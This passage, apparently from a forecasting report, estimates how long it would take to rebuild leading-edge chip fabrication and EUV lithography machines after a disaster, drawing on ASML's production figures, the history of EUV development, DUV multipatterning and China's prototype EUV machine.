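The main weakness of these records is that every fab in them could buy machines and hire experienced staff. VerWey's 635 fabs opened while the toolmakers were in business and other fabs were training engineers. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that he foresaw no bottlenecks because the company prepares capacity with its suppliers well in advance. After a disaster, nobody would have ordered machines in advance, and every replacement fab would need the same ones at the same time.

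The Arizona fabs also started with a process that already worked in Taiwan. This helps explain why the first one, as the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports, reached yields comparable to those in Taiwan. When TSMC has to develop the process as well, Wei's estimate rises from three to five years to five to seven. He was speaking of A14, the generation after 2 nanometres, and TSMC's engineers can learn from a working 2-nanometre line as they develop it. A company that had lost its process and had no such line might well need longer.

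The records are a fair guide to how long rebuilding would take after a regional loss, at least for the companies that survive it. If every leading-edge fab were gone, the records would still be a good guide to construction times, but ramping up production could take much longer than one or two years. If the toolmakers were gone too, a government could finish a cleanroom within about a year and a half but would have no tools to install in it.

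## How fast lithography machines could be replaced

If every leading-edge fab were gone but ASML and its suppliers were unharmed, the time needed to replace the EUV machines would depend mainly on how many had been lost and how many ASML could make each year. The forecasters who estimated recovery times for Taiwan gave neither number, but ASML's recent reports make it possible to estimate both.

### How many machines, and how many a year

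Patel estimated in March 2026 that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to the *Strategic report* in its latest annual report. Four of those 48 were a newer type called high-NA, which prints finer detail and is not yet in volume production. ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at about 65 standard machines. That output would bring the world's stock to between 315 and 365 by the end of 2026. Memory chipmakers own some of these, so a loss of 350 machines is close to the worst case.

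In July 2026, ASML planned to raise its EUV capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was studying another 30 per cent increase for 2028, to about 110. By October it expected demand to exceed supply in both years and was looking for ways to go beyond the 2028 figure, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

At the end of 2025, ASML had orders worth €38.8 billion, about 1.6 times that year's sales of machines. At that rate of sales, a new customer would have waited roughly a year and a half for a machine. The queue has probably grown since, because some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. After a disaster, the queue would matter less, since ASML could send machines it was already building for the lost fabs to their replacements.

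### The replacement sum

Suppose the world has lost N machines. ASML makes r machines in the first year, and its output then grows by a fraction g every year. After T years it has made r((1 + g)^T − 1)/g machines in total. Setting this equal to N and solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + gN/r) / ln(1 + g).

If output stays constant, the replacement time T is N/r, the number of machines to replace divided by the number made each year. Replacing 300 machines at 50 a year takes 6 years, or about 4.3 years if output grows from that rate by 20 per cent a year.

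Those figures would have been about right for 2025. The table shows how many years it would take to replace the machines if they were lost at the end of 2026, under four assumptions about ASML's output.

| Machines to replace | 65 a year | 85 a year | 85, then 110 a year | 85, rising 30% every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (all EUV machines) | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 255 (equal capacity from faster machines) | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
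| 217 (Taiwan's share, roughly) | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the third column of results, ASML's output matches its plans and then stays constant. In the last column, output exceeds anything ASML has announced, at about 144 machines in 2029.

The second row accounts for new machines being faster. ASML's current standard model exposes 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the model before it. If the lost machines averaged 160, 255 new ones would match the output of the 350 lost. That average is a guess, because the first production machines exposed only 125 wafers an hour, while ASML has upgraded some later ones to 220.

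The third row assumes that Taiwan has 62 per cent of the 350 machines, which is its share of the most advanced logic chips according to Bloomberg Economics. This probably overstates Taiwan's share of the machines, since memory makers elsewhere have some of them.

ASML could keep making machines while builders put up cleanrooms. On the emergency schedule, the first new cleanroom is ready after 15 months, by which time ASML would have made about 112 machines. Patel calculates that three and a half EUV machines can expose all the wafers for one gigawatt of AI chips a year. So 112 machines could support 32 gigawatts a year if AI developers got all of them, which is more than the 20 gigawatts he expected the United States to add in 2026. The first replacement fabs would therefore have enough lithography machines, and some machines would probably sit in crates until more cleanrooms were ready.

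The supply of machines would limit how soon the later fabs could reach full production. If ASML keeps to its plans, it would finish the 350th machine after 3.4 years. Installing and qualifying it would take another nine months, and ramping up production another twelve, for a total of a little over five years. At 65 machines a year, the total would be about seven years. Both totals are based on how fast engineers ramp up production today, which is optimistic if no working leading-edge fab is left to copy.

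Replacing Taiwan's machines alone would take about three years, with 2.2 years for production and nine months for installation. This matches BCG and SIA's minimum estimate, which was much harder to justify when they made it, because even at ASML's 2024 rate of 44 machines a year, making 217 would take about five years. Three years is feasible now only if chipmakers outside Taiwan give up their own orders.

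Recovery could take longer than the table suggests for two other reasons. The table covers only EUV machines, but the same fabs would also need etching, deposition and measuring machines, and could not open until every kind had arrived. Also, replacing 350 EUV machines would restore only the capacity of 2026. Patel expected the world to have about 700 by the end of the decade, so a world that had just finished rebuilding would still have only about half as many as it would otherwise have had.

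### Why output is hard to raise

ASML buys about 80 per cent of each machine's materials and parts, by value, from other companies. About 900 of its 5,100 suppliers provide parts for its products. An EUV machine has 100,000 or more parts, and one late part can delay the whole machine. Doubling output therefore requires hundreds of companies to expand at about the same time.

Patel divides the machine into four main parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego. The source fires lasers at droplets of molten tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial machines. A factory in Connecticut makes the moving stage that holds the mask. The optics and the stage that holds the wafer come from Europe. During printing, the two stages move in opposite directions, accelerating at around nine times gravity, and each new layer has to line up with the one below to within about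 3 nanometres.

The optics are probably the hardest part to produce more quickly. EUV light cannot pass through glass, so the machine steers it with curved mirrors, each coated with more than 100 extremely thin layers. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its flaws would measure only millimetres, according to Works in Progress. Patel counts about 18 of these mirrors in each machine, so Zeiss would have to make about 1,200 a year for 65 machines and about 2,000 for 110. Patel calls the work artisanal and guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people at Zeiss do it.

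However, low output has also been a choice. Patel says the suppliers have lived through many booms and busts and did not believe forecasts of demand for AI chips. He himself expected ASML to reach 100 machines a year only by 2030. Four months later, ASML was studying a plan that would pass that number in 2028. Its managers told analysts in July that the expansion needed no new cleanrooms, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). If the plan works, ASML will make two and a half times as many standard EUV machines in 2028 as it sold in 2025, in response to customer demand.

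A government that guaranteed to buy every machine could probably speed this up. ASML prefers its suppliers to earn no more than a quarter of their revenue from it, so many of them have staff and equipment they could move from other work. New staff are also less of an obstacle than Patel's remarks suggest, at least at ASML, where 52 per cent of employees have been with the company for less than five years. But those employees learned alongside much more experienced colleagues, and no other industry has workshops that could switch to polishing EUV mirrors. It looks realistic for output to grow by 30 per cent a year for two or three years, but not to double every year.

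### The machines need chips and engineers

A lithography machine depends on its maker after delivery. ASML builds each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart for shipping, and reassembles and tests it at the customer's fab, which takes many months. About 10,000 of its employees support customers, day and night. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a team in Arizona where each shift gives the next a list of problems from the past twelve hours. Engineers at the machine try to fix a fault first, and if they fail, specialists in a single part of the system, such as the wafer stage, take over. Local staff solve about 95 per cent of problems and ask colleagues in the wider region for help with the rest. AI tools help with diagnosis, but ASML says EUV machines still rely heavily on human experts.

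Parts also wear out. For example, tin from the droplets builds up on the mirror that collects the light, and engineers have to replace the mirror. If ASML were lost, any surviving EUV machines would probably fail one by one as spare parts ran out.

If ASML survived and the fabs did not, engineers who had serviced EUV machines could install new ones. This would help a great deal, since ASML would be delivering far more machines than in 2025. But many of these engineers work inside the fabs, and a sudden disaster could kill them.

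The machines also contain chips. Each has over 100,000 sensors and actuators (devices that move or adjust something), along with electronics to read and control them. Patel says lithography machines do not need very advanced chips, so older fabs could keep making most of the chips they use after the leading-edge fabs were gone. The computers that calculate mask patterns and corrections benefit from advanced processors, but ASML could use some already in data centres.

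Engineers can also redesign a machine when a chip is no longer available. ASML has done this for the PAS 5500, a lithography machine it introduced in the early 1990s and wants to keep in service until at least 2035. About ten years ago, the company started redesigning circuits that used obsolete parts. Experienced engineers were retiring, so it also had to recover documentation and reverse-engineer some of its own equipment. Nearly all these machines are still in use, which is encouraging. But ASML did the work over years, on a machine much simpler than an EUV machine. After a disaster, it might have to replace a missing chip in an EUV machine within months.

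### Printing fine patterns with older machines

Chipmakers could also return to immersion DUV, which they used for their finest patterns before EUV. A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25 for tightly packed lines printed in one exposure. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so it cannot print such lines narrower than about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres. The finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip are roughly 20 nanometres wide, so an EUV machine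 can print them easily but a DUV machine cannot print them in a single exposure.

Multipatterning gets around this limit. One method divides a dense pattern among several masks so that each exposure prints only widely spaced lines. For example, engineers can print and etch every third line, then repeat the process twice for the lines in between, recoating the wafer each time.

Another method uses spacers, the thin side walls that chipmakers also form around transistor gates. Engineers form a spacer on each side of a printed line and then remove the line, leaving two narrow lines in its place. Repeating the procedure produces four. This method makes only long parallel lines, so engineers need at least one more exposure to cut them to length.

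With EUV, one layer takes six basic operations: depositing a film, coating it with photoresist, exposing it, developing the image, etching, and removing the photoresist. If three or four DUV cycles replace the one EUV cycle, engineers deposit the film once and repeat the other five operations in each cycle. The layer then takes 16 to 21 operations, 10 to 15 more than with EUV, and needs two or three more masks. The side-wall method with one cutting exposure takes about 15 operations. These counts leave out the cleaning and measuring between steps, so the real difference is larger.

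If ten layers need this treatment, each wafer goes through 100 to 150 extra operations. If 99.9 per cent of chips survive each operation, the extra operations ruin another 10 to 14 per cent of the chips. Each exposure must also line up with the ones before it, and a small error can join two wires or cut one.

Multipatterning uses a lot of machine time too. ASML had the capacity to make about 130 immersion machines in 2026, and it plans 30 per cent more for 2027, or about 169. If an immersion machine exposed wafers as fast as an EUV machine, those 169 could replace only 42 to 56 EUV machines. Many of the immersion machines would also be needed for other layers, because DUV prints most of the layers even on the most advanced chips.

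At 5 nanometres the method becomes much more expensive. According to Works in Progress, making such chips without EUV might take as many as 100 steps, presumably counting only the patterning. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concludes that China cannot effectively pursue nodes below 7 nanometres without EUV. Both can be right, since a chipmaker may be able to print 5-nanometre chips but lose money on every wafer.

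### What SMIC has achieved

TSMC began selling 7-nanometre chips made with immersion DUV in 2018. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls, now makes 7-nanometre chips the same way. In 2026, 7 nanometres was still the most advanced node in production in China, according to AI Futures Project.

SMIC does not publish the yield of its 7-nanometre process or the number of wafers it makes with it, so it is hard to tell whether its main problem is defective chips or too few machines. It is certainly short of machines. All of China's 7-nanometre production uses ASML's DUV machines, and SMIC can expand it only with imports that the Dutch government controls, unless Chinese companies learn to make good enough machines themselves. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, but they went to many fabs, and some were less advanced.

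SMIC's experience is a poor guide to how much a determined rebuilding effort could produce. After a disaster, a chipmaker outside China could buy ASML's best immersion machines, and ASML's engineers would help run them. It could also buy etching and measuring tools that SMIC cannot get, and hire people who set up TSMC's 7-nanometre process, if they survived.

### What an older node costs in AI performance

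Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, from the 4-nanometre generation, perform 1,000 to 2,000 trillion, but each joins two pieces of silicon in one package. Per piece of silicon, Blackwell is only 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast as the A100, and some of that improvement comes from better design.

Patel thinks such comparisons understate the loss. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. A chip with smaller transistors can do more of the work itself, so it spends less time waiting for data. He points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have only two or three times the raw speed of the previous generation, Hopper, but perform about 20 times better when two Chinese models generate 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

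But Hopper and Blackwell are made on the same node, as Patel himself says, so a 20-fold improvement between them must come from design, memory and networking rather than smaller transistors. Engineers could use some of those improvements in a new 7-nanometre chip, though Patel thinks others would be impossible. Huawei has already put two processors in one package to make up for its older node.

As a rough estimate, if a new 7-nanometre AI chip did a third as much computing as a leading-edge chip of the same size, and the yield was 50 per cent instead of 80, each wafer would provide about a fifth as much computing. The chips would also use more electricity for the same work, and developers would need more of them for each model. This would be expensive, but the chips would still be useful. According to Patel, newer AI models are better and cheaper to run than those of a few years ago, so a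 chip of a given speed is now worth more.

### How much sooner AI chips could return

The older route's greatest advantage is that some production might never stop. Fabs that make 7-nanometre chips do not count as leading-edge, so they could survive the loss of every leading-edge fab. SMIC could keep making AI chips for Huawei as long as its supplies lasted. Other surviving 7-nanometre fabs could restart an old design such as the A100. With masks ready, they would finish the first chips in four to six months, about a year and a half before a new EUV fab started volume production on the emergency schedule. If TSMC's older fabs in Taiwan were also lost, much less of this capacity would remain outside China.

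Setting up new 7-nanometre lines would save less time. A company could take immersion machines from fabs that make less urgent chips and install them in an existing cleanroom. Under the emergency schedule's assumptions, the line would start production in month 9, compared with month 24 for an EUV fab in a new building. But an EUV line could start just as soon in a suitable existing cleanroom, and ASML would be finishing about seven EUV machines a month, so the 7-nanometre line would save 15 months only where older cleanrooms were unsuitable for EUV.

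If enough 7-nanometre fabs survived, the wait for new AI chips would fall from about two years to about six months, and Huawei's customers might not have to wait at all. Production would still be small at first. Each 7-nanometre wafer would provide a fifth of the computing of a leading-edge wafer, so it would take five 7-nanometre fabs to match one leading-edge fab of the same size. Most of the older fabs would become uneconomic for AI once several EUV fabs had opened, but they would supply AI developers during the two years when a complete stop would otherwise be most likely.

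## How extreme ultraviolet lithography was developed the first time

If ASML and its suppliers were lost, somebody would have to develop the EUV machine again. The first development took 33 years, from the first projected images in 1986 to the first phones with EUV-printed chips in 2019. But the engineers spent years not knowing whether the idea would work, tried several light sources that failed, and often ran short of money. People who still had the records and skills would avoid some of these delays. How long they took would depend on how much of the 33 years was spent on work they would have to repeat.

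### How the machine makes and uses its light

The machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres wide. A weak pre-pulse first spreads the droplet into a wider, thinner target. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser then turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. ASML puts the plasma's temperature at 40 times that of the sun's surface. The plasma emits 13.5-nanometre light in all directions. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers part of this light and sends it to the scanner, the part of the machine that does the printing.

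Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the scanner uses mirrors in a vacuum. The mirrors have alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each less than 4 nanometres thick, and the weak reflections from these layers add up to a strong one. The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern on it in a material that absorbs the light. More mirrors then project the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size on the mask.

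Even the best of these mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light, so eleven reflections leave about 2 per cent (0.7¹¹). *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, a 2017 review by Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues at ASML's subsidiary Cymer, gives the power needed at each point to print 100 wafers an hour. The laser has to deliver more than 20 kilowatts, of which about 5 per cent, or 1,000 watts, becomes usable EUV light. The collector misses some of this light and gas in the chamber absorbs more, so about 200 watts enter the scanner. Little more than half a watt reaches the wafer, about one part in 36,000 of the laser's power. Mirrors alone would leave 4 watts, so the scanner must have other large losses.

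Small flaws in the mirrors matter because the losses multiply. If each mirror reflected 65 per cent of the light instead of about 70 per cent, eleven reflections would leave 0.9 per cent instead of about 2 per cent, and a rebuilder would need a source more than twice as powerful to compensate.

### From a sceptical audience to a test machine

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, wanted to print chips with X-rays but had no lens or mirror that could focus them. He came across a paper on the first multilayer mirrors for these wavelengths, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by the optics society SPIE. He used such mirrors to project images and presented the results in 1986. His audience seemed unwilling to believe that he had bent X-rays into an image, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

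American researchers had the same trouble. In 1986 a group at Bell Labs proposed a similar project to the US government, whose reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres. About two years later, Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented his own plan and met such hostility that he vowed never to speak about the subject again. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), written for ASML, recounts that a manager from Bell Labs telephoned Hawryluk a week later and went on to persuade the Department of Energy to pay for research.

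For the next few years the effort stayed small. Kinoshita worked with about five other people, and NTT preferred other methods. The American laboratories got a national programme in 1994, but the Department of Energy soon cut its funding. Intel, which needed ever smaller transistors to keep selling its processors at high prices, paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 it formed a consortium, EUV LLC, with the chipmakers AMD and Motorola. The consortium agreed to pay three national laboratories $250 million over three years, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). Many in the industry still expected another method to win, and a task force of American chip companies that year ranked EUV fourth, behind printing with X-rays at close range, electron beams and ion beams.

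Progress was quick once the work had money. By early 2001 the laboratories had built the Engineering Test Stand, a complete prototype with a light source, mirrors and moving stages. *System integration and performance of the EUV engineering test stand* (Tichenor, Ray-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2001) reports that they had been working to a schedule six months faster than the original. The prototype printed lines 100 nanometres wide, the size that reviewers had dismissed 15 years earlier.

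The test stand was far too dim for production. Its 40-watt laser struck a jet of xenon gas, which turned about 0.1 per cent of the energy into EUV light, or 0.04 watts before any losses. *Performance upgrades in the EUV Engineering Test Stand* (Tichenor, Replogle and colleagues, 2002) reports that the team switched the following year to one 500-watt section of a larger laser, and each exposure then took about four seconds. A production machine has to expose a whole wafer, with dozens of chips, in about half a minute.

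### Eighteen more years to a product

ASML had joined EUV LLC in 1999. In 2001 it gave a small team modest resources to build a prototype. In 2006 it shipped two demonstration machines, one to the Belgian research centre IMEC and one to a college in Albany, New York. The Albany machine printed the first full-sized test chips in 2008. ASML shipped its first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and its first production model in 2013. Chipmakers began to invest heavily in 2018. Samsung sold the first phones with EUV-printed chips in 2019, and TSMC's 5-nanometre chips followed in 2020.

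All this was much later than the developers had expected. EUV LLC had planned a machine ready for fabs in 2004. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted he had been off by 13 years.

The power of the light entering the scanner was the main measure of progress. The table combines ASML's figures with those of Fomenkov and colleagues. The 2012 figure comes from *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012), the 2017 figure from *The secret of EUV generation* (Laser Focus World, 2017), and the 2026 figure from TechSpot.

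| Year | EUV power (watts) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | First pre-production machine |
| 2011 | Up to 10 | Machines at chipmakers |
| 2012 | 20 | Five machines at chipmakers |
| 2013 | 50 | Development systems |
| 2014 | Over 40, later 80 to 100 | First production model |
| 2015–2016 | 210 | One-hour demonstration |
| 2017 | 250 | Demonstration |
| 2018 | 250 | Volume production, 125 wafers an hour |
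| 2022 | 500 | Prototype |
| 2025 | 1,000 | Demonstration |
| 2026 | 600 | Latest production machines |

Companies demonstrated EUV light sources years before customers could use machines with the same power. Cymer reported a 50-watt source in 2009, according to a lecture by Endo, but chipmakers did not have that much power until 2014 or later. Van Gerven (2026) reported in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that the 1,000-watt source was also still a proof of concept in February 2026. ASML plans to sell it before 2030.

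### What it cost

The early research was cheap. In 1992, Intel approved $200 million for its own work, and Works in Progress puts EUV LLC's spending at over $270 million in six years. The American defence research agency DARPA estimated that its advanced lithography programme cost $1 billion before it closed in 2005, though some of that went to rival methods.

Turning the prototype into a product cost far more. By 2012 ASML was short of cash, and its three largest customers agreed to pay for further development in return for shares. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer for $2.5 billion, and by 2015 it was spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Works in Progress cites estimates that the whole industry had invested over $20 billion in EUV by 2014. These sums overlap, so adding them together would count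 some of the money twice.

Even so, by Haines's lower estimate, the world would lose $20 billion in the first 12 days of a halt at TSMC. A government rebuilding EUV could afford to fund the whole programme again and back several competing designs at once.

### The light source

The light source took the longest to develop. Cymer began work on it in 1997, and ASML had a source good enough for production 21 years later. Cymer took the first nine of those years to find the combination of fuel and laser that ASML uses today.

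EUV LLC started with six candidate light sources, and its researchers met every six months to rate them. Plasma made by firing a laser at tin initially came last. The test stand used xenon, which is clean but emits poorly at the EUV wavelength. Cymer also used xenon at first, but heated it with an electric discharge instead of a laser. It gave up the discharge method in 2004. In *High-volume manufacturing requirements drive EUV source development* (Semiconductor Digest, 2005), its engineers explained that the electrodes had reached the limits of known materials and cooling methods at power levels still too low for production.

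That article recommended lithium droplets and an ultraviolet laser. By November 2005 Cymer had a prototype that fired the ultraviolet laser at tin instead, which Hansson (2005) presented at an EUV conference. By June 2006 the company was using a carbon dioxide laser on tin droplets, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Cymer first to reach 100W EUV milestone*. So the leading experts on EUV sources changed both the fuel and the laser within about a year of publishing their choice. Even a rebuilder who knew only to use tin and a carbon dioxide laser would avoid most of these nine years.

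The next twelve years were mostly engineering, with one more false start. *ASML Selects Cymer for EUV Light Source* gave 2008 as the planned date for the first shipment, but customers did not get the sources until late 2010. In these early sources, the droplet itself served as one of the laser's mirrors, so the laser fired at the right moment without any timing equipment. This design was simple and stable, but engineers could not control the shape of the pulse, and only 0.8 per cent of the laser energy became usable EUV light. Cymer replaced it with a design that generates a small pulse separately and then amplifies it. Cymer also added the pre-pulse, which raised efficiency to about 2.5 per cent by 2013. Better lasers and thinner targets raised it to 5 per cent by 2016.

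Between 2011 and 2016, the power available for printing rose about 21-fold. Efficiency rose sixfold and laser power only about two and a half times, so most of the gain came from learning how to shape the tin and the pulse. If those settings were on record, engineers could aim for them from the start, but they would still need to build a 20-kilowatt laser that could reproduce them.

The source power that chipmakers wanted also kept rising, from a few watts in 1996 to 115 watts in 2005, 180 watts in 2009 and more than 200 by 2017. EUV had to compete with immersion DUV machines that were improving every year, so a slow EUV machine had no buyers, though it would have them after a disaster. If throughput is roughly proportional to power, a 100-watt source prints about 50 wafers an hour. ASML reached 100 watts two or three years before it reached 250, and a rebuilder who only wanted the first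 working chips could stop at 100.

### Mirrors, masks and photoresist

Most experts had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but Zeiss showed fairly early that it could make them. The American programme needed mirrors with errors three to five times smaller than anybody could achieve in 1996, and an outside supplier took only about five years to deliver two sets. The first obstacle was measuring the errors so that polishers could correct them. Livermore therefore developed an instrument that compares the mirror's surface with a nearly perfect spherical wave of light, and installed copies at the supplier.

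The second set of mirrors had shape errors of about a quarter of a nanometre, half those of the first set. But one mirror changed shape when the supplier machined its edge after polishing, and all of them were rougher than planned. After coating, each reflected 64 to 67 per cent of the light. The set had only four mirrors, for a machine with a numerical aperture of 0.1, compared with 0.33 on today's standard machines. Zeiss and ASML spent many more years on the larger and more strongly curved mirrors that production needed. A rebuilder could copy the design and the measuring method from records, but would have to repeat the polishing, coating and checking.

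Masks took longer to develop. A flaw in a mask's reflective layers appears on every chip printed with it. Japanese researchers made masks one of three main lines of work in 1998, and defect-free masks were still on the industry's list of unsolved problems in the mid-2000s. By 2012 the light source was the last major problem, according to VerWey, which suggests that masks took about 14 years to become good enough. This was probably partly because the work was split among so many companies. VerWey lists more than 15 that make the blank plates or the machines that coat, write, clean, inspect and repair masks. Few of them would have wanted to build a special machine for EUV while it looked likely to fail.

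The problem with photoresist was how much light it needed. In 2001 the test stand used a resist that needed about 6 millijoules per square centimetre. Cymer's 2005 target of 115 watts assumed a resist that needed 5, and its engineers warned that the real figure might be 10 or 20. The calculations that Fomenkov and colleagues published in 2017 imply 20. Very fine lines come out ragged if too little light forms them, so chemists could not simply make the resist more sensitive. Chipmakers solved the problem largely by waiting for stronger light sources.

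Chipmakers also had to learn how to use the new machines. Benschop says that after ASML launched them, chipmakers needed one or two nodes before they could make commercial products with EUV, because they had to adjust masks, resist and design software to one another. Engineers who had already run EUV production would have much less to learn the second time, provided the rebuilt machines behaved like the old ones.

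### Keeping the machines running

Light sources for extreme ultraviolet lithography had to be reliable as well as bright. In 2012 the first sources at chipmakers were available only 70 per cent of the time (Fomenkov, Brown and colleagues, *Light sources for EUV lithography at the 22-nm node and beyond*, 2012). By 2021 sources on over 85 machines in fabs were available 92 per cent of the time, at more than ten times the power (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing*, 2021).

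The collector mirror was the weakest part because it faces the exploding tin. In 2005 Cymer estimated that an unprotected collector would survive several million pulses, or minutes of use. The company thought production would require more than 100 billion. Engineers filled the chamber with low-pressure hydrogen, which slows the tin particles and reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas that pumps can remove. By 2017 some collectors had lasted more than 100 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, 100 billion pulses take about 23 days of continuous firing. The original goal for the most important parts was 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years.

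Much of this work had to be done on machines in a real fab. From about 2014, engineers from TSMC and ASML worked together until a machine could expose 500 wafers a day for a month. They redesigned the droplet generator to make droplets about half the size, so that less tin landed on the collector. Five hundred wafers a day is about 21 an hour, a sixth of the rate ASML advertised in 2018.

A rebuilder would know about hydrogen and small droplets from the start. But every new machine would have its own leaks, impurities and misaligned parts. Some faults appear only after months or a year of use, and testing many parts at the same time doesn't reveal them any sooner.

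### How many years could a rebuilder skip?

The table below divides the 33 years by what mainly held up progress. The numbers are judgements, since several kinds of delay often occurred at once, and moving two or three years between columns would be just as reasonable.

| Period | Doubt about whether it would work | Dead ends | Waiting for money or customers | Engineering to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
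| 1986–1997 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1997–2001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2001–2006 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2006–2010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2010–2019 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **5** | **16** |

Most of the doubt came before EUV LLC, when a handful of people worked on an idea that most of their colleagues rejected. Doubt returned later, and in 2005 one conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV, but by then teams on three continents were working on it. The dead ends were the wrong fuels and lasers tried up to 2006 and the simple laser design that Cymer abandoned after 2010. The waiting included the slump after the dot-com crash, when chip sales fell by 32 per cent, and ASML's shortage of cash before 2012. It also included a period in the 2000s when chipmakers found that they could keep improving chips with DUV and lost some interest in EUV.

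A rebuilder with records and a determined government would skip nearly all of the time in the table's first three columns, about half of the total. The records would also save them from repeating smaller investigations that the table does not show. For example, early researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nanometres before settling on 13.5, and ASML had to find out which materials release gases in a vacuum and spoil the mirrors.

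The remaining 16 years could shrink too. The original developers worked on mirrors in the 1990s and got a good light source only in the 2010s, whereas a rebuilder could start on every part at once. The best evidence for how long the core work takes comes from 2013 to 2018. By 2013 Cymer had tin, a carbon dioxide laser and the pre-pulse, and ASML had its customers' money, yet they needed five more years to raise the light source's power from 50 watts to 250 watts in production. During those years they were still discovering better settings that a rebuilder would already know. But ASML also had working suppliers, and a rebuilder who had lost Zeiss and Trumpf would first need new workshops for mirrors and lasers. Five years therefore looks optimistic for the first commercially useful machine, and it would take about 16 if the engineering went no faster than before.

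Rebuilding the whole stock of machines would take longer still. ASML shipped its hundredth EUV machine in December 2020, ten years after the first pre-production one, and the world now has about 350.

### One history

How long EUV took to develop depends on where one starts counting. Volume production came 33 years after Kinoshita's talk, 21 after the start of ASML's programme, 12 after the first carbon dioxide and tin source, and five after the 50-watt systems of 2013. A forecaster can choose any of these figures to support an argument, but each corresponds to a different starting point for a rebuilder.

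There has also been only one success, though Nikon came close to a second. It was one of the world's best lithography companies, and in 2007 it announced that Intel and a Japanese joint venture would receive its first two EUV machines. It gave up in 2011 because of rising costs. Nikon's withdrawal might mean that the technology is too difficult for most skilled companies, or only that Nikon saw little profit in coming second. The US government had also kept Japanese toolmakers out of EUV LLC, so Nikon lacked some of the help that ASML received.

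Most of the detailed accounts come from ASML and Cymer, whose reputations benefit if the achievement looks nearly impossible. However, their old forecasts were too optimistic. In 2005 Cymer expected to produce more than 100 watts of extreme ultraviolet light within a few years, using a fuel it soon dropped. A rebuilding team would know which fuel works, but it could be just as overconfident about everything else.

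Conditions have also changed since then. ASML says AI models could cut one simulation of gas flow in the light source from 24 hours to seconds, which would let engineers try many more designs before building anything. But ASML developed EUV while it was earning money from DUV machines and could buy precision parts from companies around the world. A disaster that destroyed the toolmakers might destroy many of those suppliers too.

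The hardest thing to judge is how much faster the work would have gone with unlimited money. The laboratories built the test stand, a complete prototype, within four years of getting proper funding, which suggests that it would have gone much faster. The years after 2012 are evidence against this, because volume production still took until 2018 even though ASML's customers had committed $6 billion and TSMC's engineers were working beside ASML's on the machines.

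## China's attempt to reproduce lithography machines, and forecasts from it

China has been trying to build its own EUV machine since about 2019, because export controls prevent it from buying one from ASML. This is the closest test so far of how quickly engineers could rebuild EUV without ASML. The Chinese engineers know that the technology works and have generous funding, so they avoid most of the doubt and waiting that delayed its original development. By August 2026 they had a prototype but had not made chips with it, according to James in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

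### The prototype in Shenzhen

The machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and nearly fills a factory floor. Its builders finished it in early 2025, and Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed it that December. ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team tried and failed to build one that small, then made a much larger one to get more power. It produced EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

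The team includes former ASML engineers, among them recent retirees born in China. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' knowledge. China offered such recruits signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which the AI Futures Project cites, seven experts rated people with technical know-how as China's most important need in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

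The project also trains about 100 recent graduates by having them take apart and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines. Those who succeed get a bonus. A camera at each desk films the work, so the project presumably has a record of handling techniques that drawings wouldn't show.

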